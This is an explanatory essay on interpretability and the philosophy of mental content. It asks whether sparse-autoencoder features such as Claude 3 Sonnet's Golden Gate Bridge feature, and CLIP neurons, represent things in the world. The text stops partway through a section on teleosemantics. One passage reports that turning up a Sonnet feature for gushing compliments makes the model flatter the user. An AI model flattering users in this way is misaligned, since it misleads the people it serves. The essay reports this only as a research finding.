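# Do steering experiments and responses to both images and words show that a neural network's features represent things in the world?

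## Features, their labels and what a label can claim

Interpretability research studies what happens inside a neural network between its input and its output. Much of this research involves finding pieces of internal activity, called "features", that occur with one recognisable subject, and naming each feature after that subject. The most famous is the "Golden Gate Bridge" feature in Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model that Anthropic released in 2024.

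Two findings seem to support such names. When researchers set the bridge feature to a high value, the model's answers to almost any question mentioned the bridge. The same feature also responds to pictures of the bridge and to its name in several languages. These findings might justify naming the feature after a thing in the world, or only after a kind of input. The answer depends on what a feature is and on what it takes for a machine's internal state to represent a bridge.

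### Tokens, activations and features

Before a language model processes text, software cuts it into tokens, which Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, describe as full words, word-parts such as "-ing", punctuation marks and other linguistic symbols. The model turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and uses the vectors of the text so far to estimate how probable each possible next token is. Training repeats this on an enormous body of human writing, adjusting the model's weights after each estimate so that the token that really came next would have been more probable.

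The numbers pass through many layers of computation between input and output, and the numbers at a given layer for a given token are called activations. In its plain-language account of the work on Claude, Anthropic describes them as "a long list of numbers" without a clear meaning. Looking at one number (one "neuron") at a time did not help its researchers much, because each concept involved many neurons and each neuron took part in many concepts.

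The usual explanation is superposition. A network has more distinctions to encode than it has neurons, so it encodes them as overlapping patterns across many neurons. A list of D numbers is a point in a space of D dimensions, and a pattern across neurons is a direction in that space. In a space with thousands of dimensions, the number of directions almost at right angles to one another can far exceed the number of dimensions, so many patterns can share the same neurons with little interference. In most current work, a feature is one of these directions. Sometimes a single neuron responds selectively enough to one thing to count as a feature on its own. The best-known cases come from CLIP, a model trained on images and captions.

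### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

Nobody knows the directions in advance, so researchers train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to find them. It takes in the model's activations and has to give them back as a sum of a few features out of a very large stock. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied the method to activations from halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, and the formulas here are theirs in a lighter notation. The first step, the encoder, computes how active each feature is:

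$$s_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(\mathbf{w}_i \cdot \mathbf{a} + b_i)$$

Here $s_i$ is the strength at which feature $i$ is active, and $\mathbf{a}$ is the list of D activations for one token, after rescaling to a standard size. Each feature has its own list of D weights, $\mathbf{w}_i$, and a fixed offset, $b_i$. The dot means multiplying each activation by its weight and adding up the results. ReLU replaces any negative total with zero. With two activations, weights of 1 and −1 and an offset of −1, the activations (3, 1) give 3 − 1 − 1 = 1, so the feature is active at strength 1. The activations (1, 3) give 1 − 3 − 1 = −3, which ReLU turns into 0, so the feature is off.

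The second step, the decoder, rebuilds the activations:

$$\mathbf{r} = \mathbf{c} + s_1\mathbf{d}_1 + s_2\mathbf{d}_2 + \dots + s_F\mathbf{d}_F$$

$\mathbf{r}$ is the rebuilt list, $\mathbf{c}$ is a fixed starting point and F is the number of features in the stock. Each $\mathbf{d}_i$ is a list of D numbers that gives the feature's direction. The formula multiplies each direction by how active its feature is and adds the results to $\mathbf{c}$. The ReLU means that a feature's activity can be zero or positive, but never negative. *BehaviorBox* (2025), which uses a similar autoencoder to compare language models, gives this as its reason for choosing ReLU, since features should add up.

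Training then looks for the weights that make the following quantity, the loss, as small as possible:

$$\text{loss} = \text{average of } \Big( |\mathbf{a} - \mathbf{r}|^2 + \lambda\,\big(s_1|\mathbf{d}_1| + \dots + s_F|\mathbf{d}_F|\big) \Big)$$

The average is over the training examples, and the upright bars stand for the length of a vector. The first term is the squared distance between the real activations and the rebuilt ones. The second is the sparsity penalty, which adds up the activity of all the features and so favours solutions in which most of them are at zero. The number $\lambda$ (5 in this study) sets the weight of sparsity relative to accuracy. The formula multiplies each activity by the length of its direction because the network could otherwise lower the penalty by shrinking every activity and lengthening every direction to match, which would leave the rebuilt activations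 unchanged.

Templeton and colleagues trained three autoencoders, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active per token, and the reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations. Roughly 65% of the features in the largest autoencoder were "dead", meaning they were never active in a sample of ten million tokens. An autoencoder's size also affects which features it learns. For example, a single "San Francisco" feature in the smallest autoencoder corresponds to two in the middle one and eleven in the largest. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) cites later JumpReLU, BatchTopK and Matryoshka versions, as well as a finding that autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features.

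Nothing in the loss refers to bridges or anything else outside the model. A perfect autoencoder would find parts that can be combined to rebuild the activations, but those parts need not mean anything. *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* (Grindrod, 2026) compares them to strips of printed words. If every English word were printed on its own sheet of paper and each sheet were cut into ten columns, many columns would be duplicates and could be used to reassemble many different words, but no column would have a meaning.

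### How a feature gets its name

To name a feature once it has been found, researchers run a large amount of text through the model, rank the excerpts by how strongly they activate the feature, and look for what the top excerpts have in common. The examples Templeton and colleagues print come from each feature's top 20. Nobody can read excerpts for millions of features, so a language model often does the reading. In the set-up Grindrod describes, this language model receives excerpts that activate the feature to various degrees, along with the tokens the feature makes more or less probable, and writes a description.

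Two labels for the same feature can differ because one describes what activates it and the other describes what it makes likely to come next. In one of Grindrod's examples, a feature is active on the word "growing" in a sentence from *Moby Dick*. The human label, "Words predicting me/myself/I ?", describes what is likely to follow. The automatic label mentions first-person pronouns, actions and adverbs about the passage of time, which is roughly what activates the feature.

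To check their labels, Templeton and colleagues had another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate about a thousand activations for each of four features with straightforward labels. The scale ran from 0 (the label is irrelevant to the text) to 3 (the feature cleanly identifies the text), and the strong activations scored well.

Most automatic labels describe text. Grindrod drew a random sample of 25 labels from an autoencoder for gemma-2-2b, a small open model. Eight begin with "references to" (for example, to salt, roofs or air conditioning), four with "terms related to" and two with "occurrences of". This wording is weak evidence of what the features represent, because a labeler that sees only excerpts of text will naturally describe text.

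### Vehicle, content and the snake on the retina

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) points out that interpretability researchers use the word "feature" in two senses. It can mean a component of the model, such as a neuron or a direction, or what that component responds to, such as a curve or the Golden Gate Bridge. Philosophers call the physical or computational state that does the representing the vehicle, and what it represents the content. On a road sign, the painted metal is the vehicle and the bend ahead is the content. A sparse autoencoder finds candidate vehicles, but a label makes a claim about content, which requires a theory of content to support it. To use an example from the same paper, such a theory would explain what makes a state represent cats rather than dogs or cat-shaped things.

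The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* adds one more item, the target. If someone glimpses a crumpled paper blowing down the street and sees it as a cat, the content of their mental state is *cat* and its target is the paper. The state is an error because the two don't match. Deciding what a feature represents therefore also means deciding when it misrepresents something.

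The distality problem is the difficulty for theories of content that matters most here. Suppose an animal sees a snake. Light from the snake forms a snake-shaped image on the retina, signals travel up the optic nerve, and the brain enters a certain state. That state occurs reliably when a snake is in view, and at least as reliably when a snake-shaped image is on the retina. The problem is to explain why the state represents the snake, a distal (far-off) cause, and not the image, a proximal (nearby) one. The philosopher Garson introduces it in *Do Constancy Mechanisms Save Distal Content?* through the simplest theory on offer, on which a state represents whatever reliably causes it. The snake and the image both meet that condition, so the theory gives no reason to choose the snake over the image.

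Appealing to biological function does not by itself settle which part of a causal chain a state represents. If evolution selected a visual system for responding to snakes, it also selected it for responding to the light and images through which snakes affect it, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes of such causal chains. Philosophers have proposed several solutions, some of which depend on how many different patterns of sensory stimulation can produce the same state.

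Garson distinguishes the distality problem from what philosophers call the "vertical" problem. In the vertical problem, philosophers assume that the state is about the animal in the grass and ask whether it represents the animal as, for example, a snake or something dangerous. Feature labels can also be wrong in this way, but this doesn't affect whether a label should name a bridge or a piece of text.

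### From the bridge to the output

For a language model the causal chain is longer, and it runs through people:

the bridge → people who saw it → what they wrote → tokens → activation → output tokens

Many of the writers have probably never seen the bridge and know about it from others. Coelho Mollo and Millière give the example of enriched uranium, which most people have never been near but can still think and write about. They regard a language model as one more link in such a chain of testimony. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) uses "the vector grounding problem" for the question of how, if at all, a vector at the end of the chain could be about something at the beginning.

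The causal chain from the bridge to the feature differs from the chain from the snake to the eye because the world acts on the model at two separate times. During training, many texts about the bridge shape the weights, which determine how the feature responds. During use, a single text activates the feature, and the person who typed it may be far from the bridge, looking at a postcard of it. Both times, the bridge acts on the model less directly than the snake acts on the eye. The chain is shorter with a photograph (bridge, light, camera, pixels, activation), but it still depends on someone having taken the picture.

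One can read three candidate labels off the chain, according to the link at which one stops.

| Label | What the feature represents | For the bridge feature |
|---|---|---|
| Worldly | a thing or property in the world | the Golden Gate Bridge |
| Mention-level | mentions or depictions of the thing | passages about the bridge, and pictures of it |
| Input-level (token-level where the input is text) | patterns of tokens or pixels | the tokens of the English name, or those of the Japanese name, or certain arrangements of pixels, and so on |

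Mention-level and input-level labels are easy to confuse. "That big orange bridge you cross to get from San Francisco to Marin" mentions the Golden Gate Bridge without containing its name. A text about a pub called The Golden Gate Bridge could contain the right tokens without mentioning the bridge. A passage counts as a mention because of what it is about, whereas a token pattern is the same whatever anyone means by it.

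Anthropic describes its features sometimes as representing things in the world and sometimes as responding to mentions of them. Templeton and colleagues label one feature "Golden Gate Bridge", after the thing itself, but gloss it as "Descriptions of or references to the Golden Gate Bridge". In its plain-language account, Anthropic calls the feature "sensitive to mentions of" the bridge, but later concludes that such features are probably "a faithful part of how the model internally represents the world". Templeton and colleagues also list the five features that respond most strongly to the token "Bridge" in the bridge's name. The bridge feature comes first, and the other four are all described in terms of words, phrases or names: the word "bridge" in several languages, words in phrases involving "Golden Gate", "Bridge" in the names of particular bridges, and the names of landmarks such as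 Machu Picchu.

The labelling procedure cannot distinguish between the three labels. An excerpt that mentions the bridge also contains certain tokens, and usually nobody would have written it if the bridge did not exist. A rating of 3 out of 3 is therefore consistent with every row of the table.

### Three positions and two kinds of evidence

Defenders of the worldly label hold that the feature represents the bridge itself. On this view, tokens and pixels only carry information about the bridge into the model, as a retinal image carries information about an object to an animal.

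Defenders of an input-level reading hold that the feature represents patterns in the model's input, or at most mentions and depictions of the bridge. They argue that once we know which patterns activate the feature and which tokens it makes more likely, referring to the bridge itself adds nothing to the explanation.

On the deflationary view, which the philosopher Frances Egan has developed for cognitive science, the vehicles (the internal states that carry content) are real, but the content a theorist assigns to them depends partly on the theorist's purposes. Someone studying how the model handles Japanese text and someone studying why it gets San Francisco's geography right could label the same feature differently without either being mistaken.

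Steering, or clamping, means holding a feature at a chosen value while the model runs. It looks relevant to this dispute because the top excerpts establish only a correlation between the feature and some inputs. On the usual theories of content, as Coelho Mollo and Millière explain, a state represents something only if it carries information about that thing and the system uses the state because it carries that information. If researchers turn the feature up in a conversation unrelated to bridges and the model starts talking about the Golden Gate Bridge, the feature affects what the model does. Responses to both images and words look relevant because a photograph of the bridge and its written name have no pixels or tokens in common, but both are about the bridge.

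## What was found in Claude 3 Sonnet and in CLIP

Most of the evidence comes from two studies of models that are now old. Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) examined CLIP in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, two months after OpenAI announced the model. In May 2024, Templeton and colleagues published a study of the version of Claude 3 Sonnet that Anthropic had released that March. Their paper also came out as a preprint in May 2026, so it can look newer than it is.

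### The bridge feature and text

Sonnet's layers pass on their results by adding them to a running total called the "residual stream". Templeton and colleagues studied this total halfway through the model, partly because it is smaller than the activity inside the layers and partly because they expected to find abstract features there. The bridge feature comes from the largest of their three autoencoders.

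"Scaling Monosemanticity" sought to establish two things about the Golden Gate Bridge feature and three others (for brain sciences, tourist attractions and transit infrastructure). The first was specificity, meaning that when a feature is active, its subject is reliably present in the text. The second was that changing the feature changes the model's behaviour in a way that fits its label. The paper cautions that these four features, which have straightforward labels, are not typical.

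To measure specificity, Claude 3 Opus rated how well the text matched the feature's label, on a scale from 0 to 3. A rating of 1 meant that the label was only vaguely related to the text, or was related to a part of it that was not near the token in question. A rating of 2 meant that the label was loosely related to the token, or was related to the words around it. The bridge feature's strongest activations were essentially all on references to the bridge. Its weaker activations were on similar bridges, other monuments and tourist attractions, and the ratings fell as the activations weakened.

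Templeton and colleagues also considered the feature's sensitivity, meaning whether it is active whenever a text is about the bridge. They found sensitivity harder to measure than specificity because they had no unbiased way of producing texts about a subject. As a basic check, they took the first sentence of the Wikipedia article on the bridge in Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Russian, Vietnamese and Greek, and removed any English in parentheses. The bridge feature had the highest average activation of any feature in all six sentences.

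The six sentences share no string of characters. The Greek one spells the English name phonetically, the Chinese, Russian and Vietnamese ones translate it, and the Japanese and Korean ones do both. So the feature does not depend on one spelling. However, most of the sentences also describe the bridge as a suspension bridge and give its location, so the check can't separate a response to the name from a response to the description. One sentence per language is also a very small sample.

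### Pictures of the bridge

The feature is also active on photographs of the bridge. Sonnet had already learned to process images before the autoencoder was trained on its activations. Those activations all came from text, which is what the paper's abstract means when it describes the features as "generalizing to images despite text-only training". The phrase does not mean that Sonnet learned from text alone what the bridge looks like.

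The result is therefore narrower than it sounds, though still surprising. The autoencoder learned a direction from Sonnet's activations on text, and the same direction is active when Sonnet processes a picture of the same subject. Nothing in the autoencoder's training favoured this. If the autoencoder had merely found a way to compress activations on text, we would have little reason to expect the bridge feature to be active on a photograph of the bridge.

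The image tests were informal. Templeton and colleagues picked the images by hand, mostly from Wikimedia Commons. Some features were strongly active on many images regardless of what they showed, so for one test the researchers excluded every feature that was also active on a picture of Taylor Swift. Of the rest, the bridge feature was the most active on a picture of the bridge. The next two respond in text to places and things in San Francisco and to the city's phone numbers. The fourth responds to descriptions of landmarks and nature trails.

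Some of the matches between text and images are loose. One feature that is active on discussions of backdoors in computer code is also active on pictures of hidden cameras and of jewellery with a USB drive concealed inside. These share something closer to a theme than to a kind of object. The bridge feature's text and images seem to match more closely, but because the images were hand-picked, we can't tell how often the feature fails to respond to a picture of the bridge or responds to a picture of a different one.

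### Clamping the feature

A feature could respond reliably to a subject and still do nothing in the model, as Templeton and colleagues point out. This is why they also clamped features. Their method uses the autoencoder's two steps. In the same notation as before, let $\mathbf{e} = \mathbf{a} - \mathbf{r}$ be whatever the reconstruction misses. To clamp feature $i$ at a value $v$, the researchers put $v$ in place of its activity $s_i$ in the reconstruction and then add $\mathbf{e}$ back unchanged:

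$$\mathbf{a}' = \mathbf{r} + (v - s_i)\,\mathbf{d}_i + \mathbf{e} = \mathbf{a} + (v - s_i)\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

The new activations $\mathbf{a}'$ are the old ones plus a multiple of the feature's direction. In a conversation unrelated to bridges, $s_i$ is zero, so the addition is $v\,\mathbf{d}_i$. The researchers make this change at every token position, and the remaining layers then run as usual.

The researchers express $v$ as a multiple of the feature's highest observed activity in the autoencoder's training data. Interesting effects usually required values above that maximum. They suspect this is because they were changing one feature alone, whereas in ordinary text several related features are active together. But at around 100 times the maximum, the model typically produces nonsense, such as one token repeated indefinitely.

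Anthropic clamped the Golden Gate Bridge feature to 10 times its maximum activation. When asked about its physical form, Claude normally replied that it was an AI model and had none. With the feature clamped, it answered "I am the Golden Gate Bridge" and described the bridge as its body. The clamp applies at every token, including those where the question refers to the model, which may be why the model called itself the bridge as well as talking about it.

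Anthropic let the public try the steered model for 24 hours as "Golden Gate Claude". In Anthropic's announcement, the model's suggestion for spending $10 is to drive across the bridge and pay the toll, and its love story is about a car that longs to cross the bridge on a foggy day. Clamping this one feature was enough to bring facts the model had learned about the bridge, such as its toll and fog, into the answers along with its name.

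The second experiment used the transit feature, which comes from the smallest autoencoder. In text, it responds to trains, ferries, tunnels, bridges and wormholes. Clamping the feature to 5 times its maximum activation made the model mention a bridge when it otherwise wouldn't have. This fits the label, although bridges are only one of the many things the feature responds to.

The strength of these experiments is that Templeton and colleagues labelled the features before intervening, using only texts in which the features were active. They then intervened in conversations where the features were inactive, and the model's behaviour matched the labels, though it could have been unrelated to them. They report the same agreement for more abstract features, including one for errors in code and one for addition. But they present the results as example conversations and don't measure how often clamping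 a feature produces the expected behaviour.

### The weak activations

*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a set of notes on the study, objects that the name "Golden Gate Bridge" fits the feature only at very high activations, which make up less than 10% of the total, by an estimate made by eye from a graph. By the study's own ratings, the text at a median activation is "irrelevant" to the bridge. *Comments* compares the name to calling water "the drowning liquid", which is true but extreme.

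According to the notes, the study's presentation favours strong activations. Apart from each feature's top 20 examples, Templeton and colleagues draw their examples from activation bands of equal width between zero and the maximum. If most activations fall in the lowest band, taking equal samples from every band makes strong activations look much more common than they are. The steering experiments also favour strong activations, since they set the feature to 10 times its maximum rather than a tenth of it.

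Templeton and colleagues had noticed the pattern themselves, and their paper lists several possible explanations:

- The model may use the strength of a feature to encode how confident it is that the subject is present.
- The feature may respond most to central cases and less to related ones, such as other San Francisco landmarks.
- The autoencoder may have separated the features imperfectly.
- Features whose directions are not quite at right angles may interfere with one another.
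- The label may be slightly wrong, in a way that shows up more clearly at low activations.

They don't choose between these, but they give two reasons not to worry much. The largest activations have the most effect on the model's behaviour, and setting very weak activations to zero can make features more specific without making the reconstruction much worse.

A reader who replied to the notes suggested weighting activations by their strength instead of counting them equally. Suppose a feature has 90 activations of strength 1 on unrelated text and 10 of strength 30 on the bridge. Only 10% of its activations concern the bridge, but they account for 300 of the 390 units of total strength, or 77%. The reader conceded that weak activations still affect a model's predictions somewhat, so an account of the feature that ignores them is incomplete.

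This objection is serious for anyone who wants to use the feature as a bridge detector, but it doesn't favour an input-level label over a worldly one. A passage about Alcatraz is not about the bridge and need not contain the bridge's name, so both labels fit it badly. Whether a weak activation counts as a mistake depends on what the feature represents. The weak response to Alcatraz is a small error if the feature represents the Golden Gate Bridge, but it is correct if the feature represents San Francisco landmarks in general, with the bridge as the central case.

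The feature's neighbours, the features whose directions are closest to its own, show how wide these associations are. Templeton and colleagues found features for Alcatraz and the Presidio nearby, Lake Tahoe and Yosemite further out, and tourist regions elsewhere, such as the Isle of Skye, further still. Anthropic's summary adds Governor Gavin Newsom, the Hitchcock film *Vertigo* and the 1906 earthquake. The earthquake happened three decades before the bridge opened, and the two are most likely close together because people write about both when they write about San Francisco.

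### How CLIP learned from captions

CLIP consists of two networks, one for images and one for text. It learned from pictures on the internet and the text that accompanied them. Each training step uses a batch of N images and their N captions. The image network turns each image into a vector, the text network does the same for each caption, and a score $q_{ij}$ measures how closely the vector of image $i$ points in the same direction as the vector of caption $j$. For image $i$, the training loss is

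$$-\log \frac{e^{q_{ii}}}{e^{q_{i1}} + e^{q_{i2}} + \dots + e^{q_{iN}}}$$

The fraction is the share of the total that goes to the image's own caption. With three captions, a score of 2 for the right one and 0 for each of the others gives $e^2/(e^2 + 1 + 1)$, or about 0.79. Three equal scores would give 0.33. Training adjusts both networks to bring this share closer to 1 for every image, and does the same for every caption scored against all the images. This is called contrastive training because the model learns by distinguishing the matching pair from the others.

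The image network learns whatever helps to pick out the right caption for an image, without being given labels for the objects in it. Captions often mention things that a list of visible objects would leave out. A caption for a picture taken in a stadium may name the sport or a player. If a picture contains writing, the caption may repeat it, so learning to read helps with the matching. Goh and colleagues suggest that the abstract features they found are a natural result of matching images to text. They also examined an earlier version of the model that OpenAI had trained to predict text one token at a time instead, and its features looked much the same.

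"Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks" examines only the image side of CLIP. The text it tests neurons on consists of words drawn as images, so the letters reach the network as pixels, just as a face or a tree does. A CLIP neuron that responds to both a photograph and a written name therefore responds to two very different arrangements of pixels, whereas Sonnet's bridge feature responds to both pixels and tokens.

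CLIP also connects words with their meanings in fewer scripts than Sonnet does. One neuron for positive sentiment responds to pictures of the words "Thank you", "Merci", "Danke" and "Gracias". But Goh and colleagues found no case where CLIP connected a word in a non-Latin script with its meaning. Such writing activated only the neuron for the region where people use the script. Five of the six languages in the Wikipedia check on Sonnet use non-Latin scripts.

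### Spider-Man and Halle Berry

The best-known CLIP neuron responds to Spider-Man. It is active on photographs of him in costume, on comics and drawings of him, and on a picture of the word "spider". It is also active on photographs of spiders.

This neuron became famous through comparison with a cell in the human brain. In 2005 the neuroscientist Quiroga and colleagues reported in *Nature* on recordings from electrodes deep in the brains of epilepsy patients. Some cells in the medial temporal lobe, a region involved in memory, responded to one particular person however the researchers presented that person. OpenAI describes one such cell as responding to photographs of the actress Halle Berry, sketches of her and her written name, but not to other names. Goh and colleagues compared the brain cell and the CLIP neuron with an older artificial neuron from InceptionV1, an image classifier.

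| Neuron | Photographs | Drawings | Pictures of words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human "Halle Berry" cell | Halle Berry, in and out of costume | sketches of her | "Halle Berry" |
| CLIP "Spider-Man" neuron | Spider-Man in costume, and spiders | comics, drawings and spider-themed icons | "spider" and others |
| InceptionV1 face neuron | people's faces | no significant response | no significant response |

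The table shows how CLIP differs from earlier image models and from the brain cell. Everything in the Halle Berry row concerns one woman, while the Spider-Man row includes both the character and spiders, which he resembles mainly in name and costume. The patients saw only pictures and written names, so the recordings alone don't show whether the cell represents the actress or images of her. Quiroga took the responses to mean that visual information had been connected with memories of the person, but there is no comparable evidence for the Spider-Man neuron.

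Some neuroscientists call cells like the Halle Berry one "concept neurons", but Goh and colleagues warn that this term could lead people to read too much into artificial neurons. They prefer to think of CLIP's neurons as a visual version of the topic features found in models of word meaning, which are active across things with similar associations. One neuron, for example, responds to the colour yellow and to pictures of the words "yellow", "banana" and "lemon". "Topic" describes what this neuron responds to well, and it's hard to name a single object that would describe it better.

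Goh and colleagues sampled 50 neurons from the last convolutional layer of CLIP's image network and judged 38 of them (76%) interpretable. Another nine responded to several unrelated things, each of which they could make sense of. Some neurons of this kind appear to link two topics because of similar spelling. They could not interpret the remaining three. Because the sample is small, the true share of interpretable neurons could be anywhere from 64% to 88%.

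A model can also recognise something without having a neuron for it. OpenAI reports that CLIP can often tell whether a photograph was taken in San Francisco, and sometimes in which neighbourhood, but its researchers never found a "San Francisco" neuron. They suspected that the information was in a direction across many neurons or in some more complicated pattern. Three years later, Templeton and colleagues trained an autoencoder on a different model, Sonnet, and found San Francisco features.

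### The Trump neuron

The neuron that Goh and colleagues tested most thoroughly responds to Donald Trump. It activates for photographs, caricatures and effigies of him, and for hats with his campaign slogan. Trump was the only person for whom they found a neuron in every CLIP model they examined.

To see what the neuron responds to across its whole range, from strongest inhibition to strongest activation, the researchers divided the range into equal bands and collected the same number of images for each. They sorted about 650 images by hand into categories, without knowing how strongly each image had activated the neuron. More than 90% of the images with activations over 30 standard deviations above the average were related to Trump. Values that far from the average would practically never occur in a bell-shaped distribution, but these activations have much heavier tails.

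This is better evidence than a list of top examples because it covers every level of activation. But as Goh and colleagues acknowledge, the method shows how often a strong activation involves Trump, not how often the neuron fails to respond to him. Taking equal samples from every band also hides the fact that weak activations are vastly more common than strong ones, as it does in the bridge study.

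To deal with part of this problem, the researchers searched Google Images for various people giving a speech at a microphone and measured how strongly each person's photographs activated the neuron. Trump's photographs activated it most strongly by far, while those of Mike Pence and Steve Bannon, who had worked closely with him, activated it more weakly. Photographs of Martin Luther King Jr and pictures of rainbow flags pushed its activation well below zero. Goh and colleagues describe such a neuron as a landscape of associations in which the person is "simply the tallest peak".

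CLIP's East Africa neuron is harder to interpret because its strong and medium activations seem to have different causes. The strongest come mostly from flags, country names and other national symbols. The far more common medium activations seem to depend mostly on the ethnicity of the people in the picture. The authors suggest that flags are rarer than faces but stronger evidence of a region. If so, the neuron's activation reflects the strength of the evidence about where a picture comes from. Someone who examined only the medium activations would probably label the neuron differently.

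Goh and colleagues also ran a small test that resembles steering. CLIP doesn't write text, but it scores how well a caption fits an image. They gave the image network a blank picture, artificially raised the activation of a neuron associated with an emotion, and found that the score for the matching emotion word went up. So these neurons, at least, respond to faces and written words and also affect how CLIP matches images with language.

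In both models, whether a subject gets a unit of its own depends partly on how much people publish about it. Goh and colleagues think the amount of material about a person and the strength of people's reactions to them help determine whether that person gets a dedicated CLIP neuron. CLIP's training images date from 2019, and Goh and colleagues suspect that images from 2016 would also have produced a Hillary Clinton neuron. In Sonnet, chemical elements mentioned frequently in the training text almost always had a feature in the autoencoder, and rarely mentioned ones did not. The largest autoencoder had features for only about 60% of London's boroughs, although Sonnet could list all of them.

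### Later work on single neurons

The CLIP results concern single neurons, while the Sonnet results concern features defined as directions. The case for directions looked strong in 2024, when Templeton and colleagues compared 100 random features with 100 random neurons and found the features significantly easier to interpret. For 82% of the features they tested, no neuron in any earlier layer correlated above 0.3 with the feature. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* argues that even 0.3 is far more than chance would produce, since a simulation with random numbers didn't reach 0.02.

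Since then, several researchers have gone back to neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that the neurons inside a language model's layers are as sparse a set of units as an autoencoder's features. Cammarata, a co-author of the CLIP study who now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, goes further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an informal essay from October 2026, and argues that researchers misread the classic evidence for tangled neurons. Almost no neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1 were easy to interpret, but 99 to 100% of them are after later improvements to the architecture, with the model's size and training data unchanged.

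Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons in language models have one main function, counting a neuron's positive and negative activations separately. A companion paper by Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, supports this by testing how well short descriptions fit neurons and predict their activity. It also shows that one model predicts nearly as well without most of its neurons on any given token. Keeping only the strongest 320 of 4,096 neurons in the relevant parts of each layer raised the model's prediction loss by 2.9%.

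inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, disputes how far this generalises. The post applies the same limit on the rise in loss to 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons a model needs per token falls from 37.9% in the smallest to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has so many more neurons that the number it needs is about twenty times as high. This is a disagreement about how many neurons a researcher would have to read to follow a prediction. A large model could need thousands of neurons for each token even if every one of them had a clear meaning.

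Another possibility is that one neuron carries different information at different activation strengths, as the East Africa neuron seems to. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (Haider et al., 2026) assigns concepts to ranges of a neuron's activation instead of to the whole neuron. Intervening only within the range linked to a concept still changed how the model handled that concept, and it damaged other concepts much less than switching the neuron off did. If this holds for autoencoder features too, some of the bridge feature's weak activations may have a use of their own.

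*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026, published by Anthropic) examines both what activates a neuron and what the neuron adds to the model's output. Many neurons are active on several unrelated inputs, but in the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once only about 1% of the time or less.

In one of their examples, a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, makes the token "John" more likely when the model is asked about either the password-cracking program John the Ripper or the author of the fourth Gospel. An automatic description of what activates the neuron doesn't mention "John". The neuron has one clear effect on the output, but no label that names something in the world fits it, because the program and the evangelist have nothing relevant in common except the name.

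## The view that such features represent things in the world

Anthropic argues for a worldly reading in two sentences of its plain-language account of the Claude study. Written out in steps, with the bridge feature as the example, the argument is:

1. The feature is active when the input concerns the Golden Gate Bridge.
2. When researchers turn the feature up, the model talks about the bridge.
3. So the feature doesn't just correlate with the bridge's appearance in the input. It also shapes what the model does.
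4. So the feature is probably "a faithful part of how the model internally represents the world".

The experiments support the first three steps well, but the fourth doesn't follow from them. Anthropic joins "tracks and influences" in step 3 to "represents the thing" in step 4 with "In other words", as though they were the same claim. But if the feature represented passages about the bridge rather than the bridge itself, the first three steps would still hold, because the feature would be active on those passages and turning it up would make the model write more of them.

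Templeton and colleagues are more cautious in the study itself, writing that they lack rigorous methods for checking whether their features faithfully capture the model's computations. Anyone who holds that the features represent things in the world needs a theory of content to get from step 3 to step 4.

### Information and use

Anthropic's premises are at least of the right kind. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) describes two principles that philosophical theories of content often rely on. On the information principle, a state represents X if it correlates with X under the relevant conditions, which may be those of training. On the use principle, a state represents X if it drives processing and behaviour directed at X. The information principle works well for perception but less well for abstract subjects such as democracy, and the use principle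 often leaves several candidates for X. Theorists therefore increasingly combine the two, as Anthropic does by relying on information in step 1 and use in step 2.

However, the bridge feature doesn't fit the information principle well. A neuron that detects edges is active when there is an edge in front of the animal, but the bridge feature is active when someone thousands of miles from San Francisco types a question about the bridge. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, sees this as a serious problem for theories based on information. People constantly talk about things that are absent, past or fictional, so a word is a poor sign that the thing it refers to is nearby.

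A defender can reply that the feature works more like a name than an alarm. Chalmers distinguishes concepts, such as *Golden Gate Bridge*, from propositions, such as *the Golden Gate Bridge is large*. Only propositions are true or false. If the feature corresponds to a concept, its activity is no more a claim that the bridge is nearby than writing the bridge's name would be. The feature's activity makes the computation about the bridge, and other parts of the model's activity may determine what the model represents about it.

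Chalmers thinks many features, such as the bridge feature, may correspond to concepts in this way. Others may correspond to whole propositions, such as that a piece of code is unsafe, or to attitudes, such as uncertainty. But some may not represent anything. One of Sonnet's features is active on gushing compliments, and turning it up makes the model flatter the user, so it passes the same two tests as the bridge feature. Yet Chalmers points out that someone can be sycophantic without having the concept of sycophancy, so this feature might be a disposition to flatter rather than a representation of flattery. If so, a feature can track a subject and influence behaviour without representing that subject.

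Chalmers calls it "tricky" to say whether language models represent mainly words or also the world, but he thinks they can represent at least the structure of the non-linguistic world. He also notes that on the most popular theories, what a system represents depends partly on its environment. A person's word "water" refers to H₂O because that is what fills the lakes and taps around that person. On a planet where a different liquid filled the lakes and taps, an exact copy of the person would use the word to refer to that liquid. If this is right, researchers could not settle what the bridge feature represents from Sonnet's activations alone, and would also need to know how the feature arose.

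### What training selected the feature for

Teleological theories of content, also called teleosemantics, take this historical approach. They hold that a state's content depends on its function, and that its function is what past selection favoured it for. Hearts have the function of pumping blood because selection preserved them for doing so. This leaves room for error, since a diseased heart still has that function even when it can't pump. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes versions in which the selection happens through learning or conditioning rather than evolution.

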